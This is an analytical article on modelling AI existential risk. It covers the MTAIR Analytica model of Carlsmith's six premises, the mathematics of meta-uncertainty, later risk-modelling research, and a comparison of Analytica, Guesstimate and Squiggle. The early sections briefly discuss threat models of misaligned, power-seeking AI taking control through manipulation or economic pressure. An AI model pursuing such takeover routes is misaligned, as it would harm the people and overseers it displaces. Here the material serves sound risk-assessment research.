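The 9.15% leaves out a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps and so produced no result. In the two rows that use the reviewers' spread, the model draws the six answers independently, so a simulated expert can combine one reviewer's view of alignment with another's view of whether humanity would recover. This weakens Martin, Chrisman and Englander's reading of the first row, that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%. Real reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise are probably pessimistic about others. That may be much of the reason why the median real reviewer is at 9.15% while half of the simulated ones, in the later graph, are below 1%.

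The model's last step adds "outside-view" arguments, which are based on the kind of prediction being made and ignore its details. The article discusses five, some supporting the prediction and others counting against it. For example, humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans. But past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, in part because people underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster. Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly these arguments point to catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument.

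### Does more doubt make catastrophe less likely?

With Carlsmith's values in the model, increasing the meta-uncertainty lowers the median probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.75%. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer, had reported a similar effect in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and concluded that the risk was lower than it seemed, but being less sure of one's estimates doesn't make the world safer.

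Two factors are enough to show why. Suppose catastrophe requires two events, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which of two equally credible experts is right about it. If the two questions are independent, the product is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81. Its median is 0.09, but its mean is 0.25, exactly what someone would get by using 0.5 for both factors. The mean obeys

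E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

and the covariance of independent factors is zero, so spreading them out around the same means cannot change the mean of the product.

The mean is also the right figure to use for a decision. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 81% should act as if it were 41%. The median is a poor guide here for the same reason as in the TXC example, where planning with medians hid the small chance of very many deaths.

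In the Analytica model, the mean probability of catastrophe falls slightly as the six distributions widen, because the model fixes their medians and not their means. Widening a logit-normal distribution moves its mean towards 0.5, which lowers four of Carlsmith's values and raises only the two at 40%. If σ is 2 for every premise, the mean probability of catastrophe is about 4% and the median about 1%. Holding the means of the six distributions fixed would prevent this fall in the mean.

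*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also claims that the median of a product falls as meta-uncertainty grows, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is false. If the factors are independent and lognormal with fixed medians, the product is also lognormal, and its median is the product of their medians however wide they are. Lognormal quantities can exceed 1, so they cannot strictly be probabilities, but the claim also fails for some factors that can be. If two independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, the median of their product is 0.09, the same as 0.3 × 0.3, while the mean rises to about 0.19. The effect on the median depends on whether the distribution is lopsided on a logarithmic scale. A probability estimate with a median of 0.5 can fall to a hundredth of that but can at most double, so in the logit-normal case the low draws outweigh the high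 ones and the product's median falls.

The effect reverses if survival requires several things to go right. If it requires two successes, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 as before, the median probability of survival is 0.09. The median probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.91, compared with 0.75 without meta-uncertainty. More uncertainty now seems to make catastrophe more likely, although the mean probability is still 0.75.

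This reversal requires a different view of the world, such as that of Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who lists many separate things that must all go right to avoid disaster. The article suggests that rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives would produce it, but "catastrophe happens if all six premises are true" and "catastrophe is avoided if at least one is false" are the same model and give the same distribution.

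People disagree about which view is correct, and the dispute affects the point estimates as well as the medians. The forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's steps may bias everyone who uses them towards low numbers, because they frame the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. A related worry is the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product. In a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that this was a fair question, but answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

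Martin, Chrisman and Englander think modellers should be uncertain about the framing, and propose building a model of each kind and comparing them. They also suggest a shorter, three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. The 2023 model includes neither the comparison nor the shorter argument.

### Other objections

Independence is the assumption most likely to distort the mean. In the toy case, if the same expert is right about both questions, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81 and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The article acknowledges that the covariances between Carlsmith's inputs are probably not zero, but the model cannot represent them. Conditional probabilities account for one premise affecting another, but not for the possibility that someone who misjudged how hard alignment is may have made the same mistake in several estimates. Analytica could represent this with a variable that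 affects several inputs, such as the general difficulty of controlling advanced AI, as Morgan and Henrion recommend for other models.

One of the three authors later held a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, and reported their criticisms in a comment on the article. The fellows had trouble with the third premise, which they took to mean that at least one APS system would be misaligned. That leaves open whether aligned systems would exist too. If they did, people could use them for defence, making the fourth and fifth premises less likely. Anyone estimating the probability of the fourth premise has to average over worlds with aligned defenders, worlds with early warnings, and worlds where a misaligned system appears too quickly for any response. Several fellows wanted to split the third premise into how likely people are to build misaligned systems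 and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

They also described disasters that the six steps fit badly. People might hand over power to a system that seems aligned and acquires its resources legally, or a system might take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. In such cases there may be no separate stage of trillion-dollar damage before the takeover. Other disasters might involve no power-seeking AI, only social and technological change too fast for anyone to manage. Carlsmith set out to examine one specific worry among many, so this is mainly an objection to treating the product of the six probabilities as the total risk from AI. The Alignment Newsletter made the same point when it called the 5% a lower bound.

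The outside-view weights are hard to defend because nothing in the model determines them. The fellows thought the default gave outside views too little influence and recommended equal weights. In a plain weighted average, for example, an estimate of 5% from Carlsmith's argument and an outside-view rating of 0.3 combine to about 11% at weights of three to one in favour of Carlsmith, and 17.5% at equal weights. But the model displays the weights, so a critic can change them and see how the result changes.

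Another commenter wondered whether the model would satisfy the economist Tyler Cowen, who had complained that nobody had produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. The reply was that it plausibly should, and that technical forecasts could supply the first two inputs while the later ones need expert judgement, as would an estimate of the chance of war over Taiwan. That seems a fair defence of the method, but it also shows how little of the answer comes from the mathematics. The core of the model multiplies six numbers, and nearly all the disagreement is about their values.

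### AI risk modelling in 2026

Researchers are still working on many of the same problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concentrates on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only some kinds of loss of control. Demand for risk modelling now comes partly from regulators. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and the paper reports no consensus on what that means.

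The paper compares two leading proposals. One breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, fits distributions to expert estimates and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. This resembles what the MTAIR project did with Carlsmith's premises, but the steps are much more concrete and some of the evidence comes from tests of AI systems. The other proposal uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each has a probability distribution conditional on the quantities that point to it.

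Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume independent parameters, and that the assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But modelling every dependence adds more unknown numbers, which is a reason to keep models small. The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models with different structures. Agreement among the models should increase confidence in the result, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter. The MTAIR team had wanted to compare conflicting models in this way, but built only one in detail.

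Nobody has solved the problem of validating these models, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against records of floods. The paper's partial remedies include checking whether the ranking of the important inputs stays stable when different experts supply the estimates, and running experiments on single steps, such as measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

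Some researchers doubt that breaking a risk into steps improves the estimate. One critic of a recent cyber risk model argued that asking security experts directly about the total harm would probably be more accurate. The modellers answered in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that a single number from an expert cannot show where the risk comes from, and that an explicit network "makes disagreements clear". MTAIR originally made the same case for drawing a map. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and recommends ways of describing uncertainty without probabilities. Manheim considered some such alternatives in 2021 but used distributions over probabilities for simplicity.

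Analytica rarely appears in this newer work. Jackson and colleagues list influence diagrams as one of five possible model structures, along with fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs and Bayesian networks, but don't mention Analytica, MTAIR or Carlsmith's argument. The work that most clearly builds on MTAIR is a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), which aims to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks automatically. In the *Preface*, Meyer credits the MTAIR team with proving that formal models of these arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual".

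## How does Analytica compare with Guesstimate and Squiggle?

Guesstimate and Squiggle are free tools that do part of what Analytica does. Guesstimate is a browser-based spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions instead of single numbers. Ozzie Gooen and Matthew McDermott released it around the start of 2016. Gooen now runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit that makes Squiggle, a small open-source programming language for writing estimates. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported some of MTAIR's members, has also funded QURI.

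QURI opened Squiggle to the public in 2022 as version 0.3, and the language had reached version 0.10 by early 2025. Guesstimate still works but has changed little since QURI turned to Squiggle. At the 2022 release, QURI told users that Squiggle was not a complete replacement for enterprise risk tools such as Analytica. It also advised them to check critical numbers in other software, because the language was new and probably had mathematical bugs.

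QURI listed Squiggle's strengths as readable syntax, speed on small models, some methods besides Monte Carlo, a free licence, and the ability to run inside other web pages. The weaknesses it listed were slow performance on large models, few scientific functions, almost no libraries, and being harder than Guesstimate for non-programmers to start using. Later versions let one model import another, which partly fixes the lack of libraries.

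### The same estimate in three tools

Suppose someone wants a rough estimate of how many piano tuners work in a city. They need the number of pianos, how often each one is tuned, and how many tunings one tuner can do in a year. For each input, they have a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

| Quantity | Guesstimate | Squiggle | Analytica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianos in the city | 50000 to 200000 | pianos = 50k to 200k | Pianos := Lognormal(100000, 1.524) |
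| Tunings per piano per year | 0.25 to 1 | perPiano = 0.25 to 1 | Per_piano := Lognormal(0.5, 1.524) |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 800 to 1250 | perTuner = 800 to 1250 | Per_tuner := Lognormal(1000, 1.145) |
| Tuners | = PN * PP / PT | pianos * perPiano / perTuner | Tuners := Pianos * Per_piano / Per_tuner |

Apart from sampling error, all three tools give a median of 50 tuners, a mean of about 60 and a 90% range of about 18 to 137. Calculating from the ends of the input ranges would give 10 to 250, which is too wide because it requires all three inputs to be extreme at once.

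Guesstimate and Squiggle need only the range, and assume a lognormal distribution when both ends are positive. Analytica needs the distribution and its parameters, here the median and the geometric standard deviation. For a 90% range from L to H, these are

median = √(L × H), geometric standard deviation = (H/L)^(1/3.29),

because the middle 90% of a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations. Users who don't want to do this conversion can fit a metalog, a flexible distribution designed partly for expert estimates, which Lumina lists among the program's features in Analytica's *Monte Carlo Simulation Software Comparison*. The extra work is small, and it makes the user choose a shape that the other two tools choose by default. But for an estimate this size, most people would probably still be better off with Guesstimate.

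That changes as the estimate grows. To cover 20 cities, a Guesstimate user has to copy cells. A Squiggle user turns the last line into a function of the number of pianos and applies it to a list of cities. An Analytica user only has to give Pianos an index called City, using Intelligent Arrays. Squiggle's functions are also convenient for forecasts, since a function of time can return a distribution for any year.

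### Structure, sampling and speed

| | Guesstimate | Squiggle | Analytica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | Grid of cells joined by arrows | Text | Nested influence diagrams |
| Extra dimensions | Copied cells | Functions and lists | Named indexes |
| Sampling | Plain Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo, with exact or numerical methods for some operations | Latin hypercube, plain Monte Carlo, Sobol, weighted samples |
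| Sensitivity analysis | Plots of each input against the result | The user writes the test | Importance analysis, tornado charts |
| Optimiser | None | None | In the Optimizer edition |
| Where it runs | Browser | Browser, or inside JavaScript programs | Windows, or a browser through Lumina's server |
| Code | Open source | Open source | Proprietary |

Visible structure mattered most for MTAIR's first map, which had hundreds of claims to arrange and few numbers. In December 2021, David Manheim wrote in reply to *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (Johnston, 2021) that the team had chosen Analytica "largely because of a paucity of other good options". Manheim already knew the program, and Lumina was happy to help. QURI had not yet released Squiggle for general use.

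The team had also considered software for Bayesian networks. Manheim's main objection was that experts would have to supply too many estimates. A yes-or-no node with four yes-or-no parents needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' answers, and each further parent doubles the number. Manheim also knew of no such software that let a team leave parts of the network undefined until later, as MTAIR did. Squiggle would have had the same drawback, because a formula that uses an undefined name produces an error.

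Squiggle models are plain text, which makes changes easier to track. A group can store a model on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where members propose edits, review them line by line and go back to earlier versions. One of QURI's contractors suggested that two forecasters could find their disagreements by comparing their files automatically. This would work only if both had organised their models in the same way, and it would show which lines differ but not which differences affect the conclusion. To find those, the forecasters would have to swap one assumption at a time and rerun the model.

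The choice of sampling method hardly matters for the piano tuners. With 1,000 ordinary draws, the standard error of the mean is about 1.3 tuners, far smaller than the uncertainty about the city. The choice matters more for rare disasters, because few draws land on them. In an example from Analytica's *Importance weights*, a power station has a capacity of 240 megawatts, and demand has about a 1.5% chance of exceeding it. Only about 15 draws in 1,000 would show a shortage, and those draws determine the estimated cost of penalties.

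The remedy is to draw from the dangerous region more often and then correct for having done so. In the example, 60% of draws come from the part of the distribution above 200 megawatts and 40% from the whole distribution. About 218 draws in 1,000 then show a shortage. If f is the original density of demand and g is the density restricted to values above 200, each draw x gets the weight

w(x) = f(x) / (0.4 f(x) + 0.6 g(x)).

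Draws above 200 megawatts get a weight of about 0.07 and the rest get 2.5, so weighted averages match the original distribution. The manual reports a mean revenue of $2,309 without this technique and calls the figure imprecise. An exact calculation with the same formulas gives about $2,040, so the manual's figure is too high. Neither Guesstimate nor Squiggle has a comparable built-in setting, although a Squiggle user could write the weights by hand.

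Analytica's importance analysis, which measures sensitivity, would give scores of about 0.67 each to the number of pianos and how often people tune them, and 0.21 to the tuner's workload. Analytica can also draw a tornado chart, which shows the effect of moving each input from low to high while the others stay at their middle values, sorted by size. Guesstimate's plots show the same ranking well enough in a model with three inputs, but comparing them becomes tedious with 50.

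Analytica's optimiser searches for the best decision when there are too many combinations to list. For a choice like the one in the TXC example, the cheaper editions or a few lines of Squiggle can calculate the result for each reduction on a list and pick the best. An electricity company scheduling dozens of plants would need the optimiser, but none of the published AI risk models described here needs it.

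Speed is harder to compare because nobody appears to have timed the same large model in all three tools. QURI, describing its own products, found that Guesstimate was prone to breaking down on large or demanding models and that Squiggle was much better, but still much slower than specialised statistical languages. Lumina likewise recommends its own product, Analytica, for large models, especially those with many dimensions.

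### Who can edit the model?

In May 2026, Analytica's edition comparison listed annual prices of $1,000 for Professional, $2,000 for Developer (formerly Enterprise) and $4,000 for Optimizer, unchanged since August 2025. Non-profits and educational users pay half, according to Analytica's price list. Lumina describes Professional as the least expensive of the seven Monte Carlo packages it compared in 2025, which did not include Guesstimate or Squiggle. But one of the seven, the spreadsheet add-in ChanceCalc+, has a one-time price of $1,500, which is less than two years of Professional.

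Analytica's free edition has no time limit and includes most of the Professional features, but users can only build and edit models with up to 101 objects. Objects from the standard libraries don't count towards the limit, and one variable can hold a table with millions of cells. Larger models open in a browse-only mode, in which users can change the inputs and recalculate but not alter the model, according to Analytica's page on the free edition. They also can't save the changed inputs, according to Analytica's manual.

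Because of this limit, users needed a paid licence to edit MTAIR's full map or its 2023 model, which had about 150 objects. A reader with the free edition could replace Carlsmith's six probabilities, but could not split the third premise in two, as several of the PIBBSS fellows wanted, or add a shared cause to link the premises. A project designed to expose disagreements should make such changes to the argument's structure easy. QURI made a similar complaint about commercial risk software in general, arguing that publishing a model does little for transparency if people need expensive software to run it.

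Free viewing resolves much of that complaint. Anyone with Windows can inspect every formula and run the model with their own numbers. Mac users can run Windows in Parallels or VMware, or use the Analytica Cloud Platform, which opens models in a browser on any system and gives free users 25 sessions. A group plan costs $2,000 a year for five named users, who can invite any number of others to run their models. A critic could also rebuild the core of Carlsmith's argument, since its six probabilities and their product take up only seven objects, but the 2021 map can't be rebuilt so easily.

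Another limitation of Analytica is that its code is proprietary. Users can read a model's formulas but not the source code of the program that evaluates them, and if Lumina stopped supporting Analytica, nobody else could legally maintain it. Squiggle's MIT licence lets anyone copy and modify the language. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has made a Python version called squigglepy.

### Learning from an observed result

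All three tools calculate forwards, from inputs to results. Suppose the user now finds a trade directory suggesting that the city has 100 tuners, with a geometric standard deviation of 1.2 for the error in the count. The model's median was 50, so the inputs were probably off. Bayesian inference calculates how far to revise them, using the rule

P(inputs | count) ∝ P(count | inputs) × P(inputs).

Here the median number of pianos should rise from 100,000 to about 135,000, and tunings per piano from 0.5 to about 0.68. Tunings per tuner should fall only slightly, from 1,000 to about 970, because the user was already fairly sure of that figure. Running the model forwards again would not make these revisions, and neither would typing 100 into the node for tuners, which would only replace the formula.

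According to Analytica's *Bayes nets and probabilistic belief networks*, the program can represent a Bayesian network and use it to predict symptoms from a disease, for example, but it has no built-in algorithm for inferring the disease from the symptoms. With one disease, a user can write out Bayes' rule as a formula. For a complicated network of conditions and observations, Lumina suggests other software, such as GeNIe.

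There is a partial solution in the sample weights that Analytica uses for rare events, which Analytica's manual says can also perform forms of Bayesian inference. The user runs the model as usual, then weights each draw by how probable the observation would be if that draw were true:

wᵢ ∝ P(observation | draw i).

In the piano example, draws that produce about 100 tuners get large weights and draws that produce 20 get almost none. The weighted averages of the inputs then approximate the revised estimates, but weighting makes them less precise. With this one observation, 1,000 weighted draws provide about as much information as 225 ordinary ones, by the usual measure (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². After several surprising observations, a few draws may have nearly all the weight, making the estimates unreliable.

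Lumina has two other routes, both aimed at technical users. Analytica's *Genie Library* describes a link that sends observations to GeNIe and returns the revised probabilities. The link requires the $2,000 edition and a separate licence key, and Lumina marks the guide as for its own developers only. Release 7.0 added a Python bridge, also in the $2,000 edition, that lets models use outside statistical libraries. Analytica's manual warns that users must draw the arrows into Python nodes themselves, or the program may keep showing out-of-date results. This weakens the usual guarantee that the diagram matches the formulas.

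Guesstimate and Squiggle are no better than Analytica at backward inference. QURI lists its absence among Squiggle's weaknesses and directs people who need it to probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC, which are designed to update estimates from data. Manheim acknowledged the same limit in Analytica in 2021, saying it could not easily do many of the things people use Bayesian networks for. For example, if a company caught a deployed AI system seeking power, users of the 2023 model would have to decide for themselves how much to raise the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises.

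### What language models change

Language models can now do some of the work that made Analytica harder to start with than a spreadsheet. In release 6.5, Lumina added Assista, an assistant that can explain a model, write a formula, fill in descriptions, or build a first model from a request such as "help a shoe shop set its prices". It also works in the free edition. Lumina warns in the release notes that Assista is "sometimes confused or wrong". According to Analytica's *Assista* page, it also sends parts of the model and the whole conversation to OpenAI and to Lumina's server, which logs them. That could rule it out for confidential work.

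In June 2026, Analytica's current release was 7.0, and its release notes described 7.1 as under development. Version 7.1 will let users give Assista a paper and ask it to build the model the paper describes. If that works well, it would save much of the labour of a project like MTAIR, but someone would still have to check that the model matches the paper's argument.

Release 7.0 also let outside AI agents use the program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use other software. The MCP server is part of the Analytica Decision Engine, a $12,000-a-year version without the usual interface. Users can connect the server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can then run models. With two servers installed, Claude Code can also compare a model's results in different releases of Analytica.

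The desktop program has a separate MCP feature, which Lumina calls experimental and intends for its own staff. A modeller writes a function, describes when an agent should use it, and adds a tag that makes it available. For now, the functions accept only single numbers and text, so an agent cannot pass in a table, even though Analytica is built around tables. According to Analytica's manual, the connection has no authentication, so any program running on the same computer could call the functions.

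QURI released its own assistant, Squiggle AI, around the start of 2025. It takes a question in plain English, has a language model write the Squiggle code, runs the code and tries to repair any errors. Because a Squiggle model is only text, a language model can write one without a special connection, and the user can read exactly what it produced. Squiggle AI reduces the disadvantage for people who can't program, but they may still be unable to tell whether the code is right, and a diagram would help them more with that.

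*LAMDA*, a study published by INFORMS, tested whether language models can build influence diagrams from written descriptions. The researchers prompted a model to list the parts of a diagram, checked its output, and had it regenerate whatever failed. On a set of typical decision problems under risk that they assembled, the method identified the key factors and relationships effectively and made better decisions than language models working alone. It also beat standard techniques such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The comparison suggests that the diagram itself helps, although checking and regenerating the output may account for some of the gain.

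The researchers then extended the method to combine opinions from several sources, and applied it to discussions among groups of disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. They have made the data and code public, according to the *LAMDA* talk abstract. The pandemic exercise is closer to what MTAIR attempted, because both involve experts who may disagree and have no agreed list of variables. It is also harder to score, because a hypothetical pandemic has no outcome to compare with the diagram. The researchers still expect people to review and refine what the method produces.
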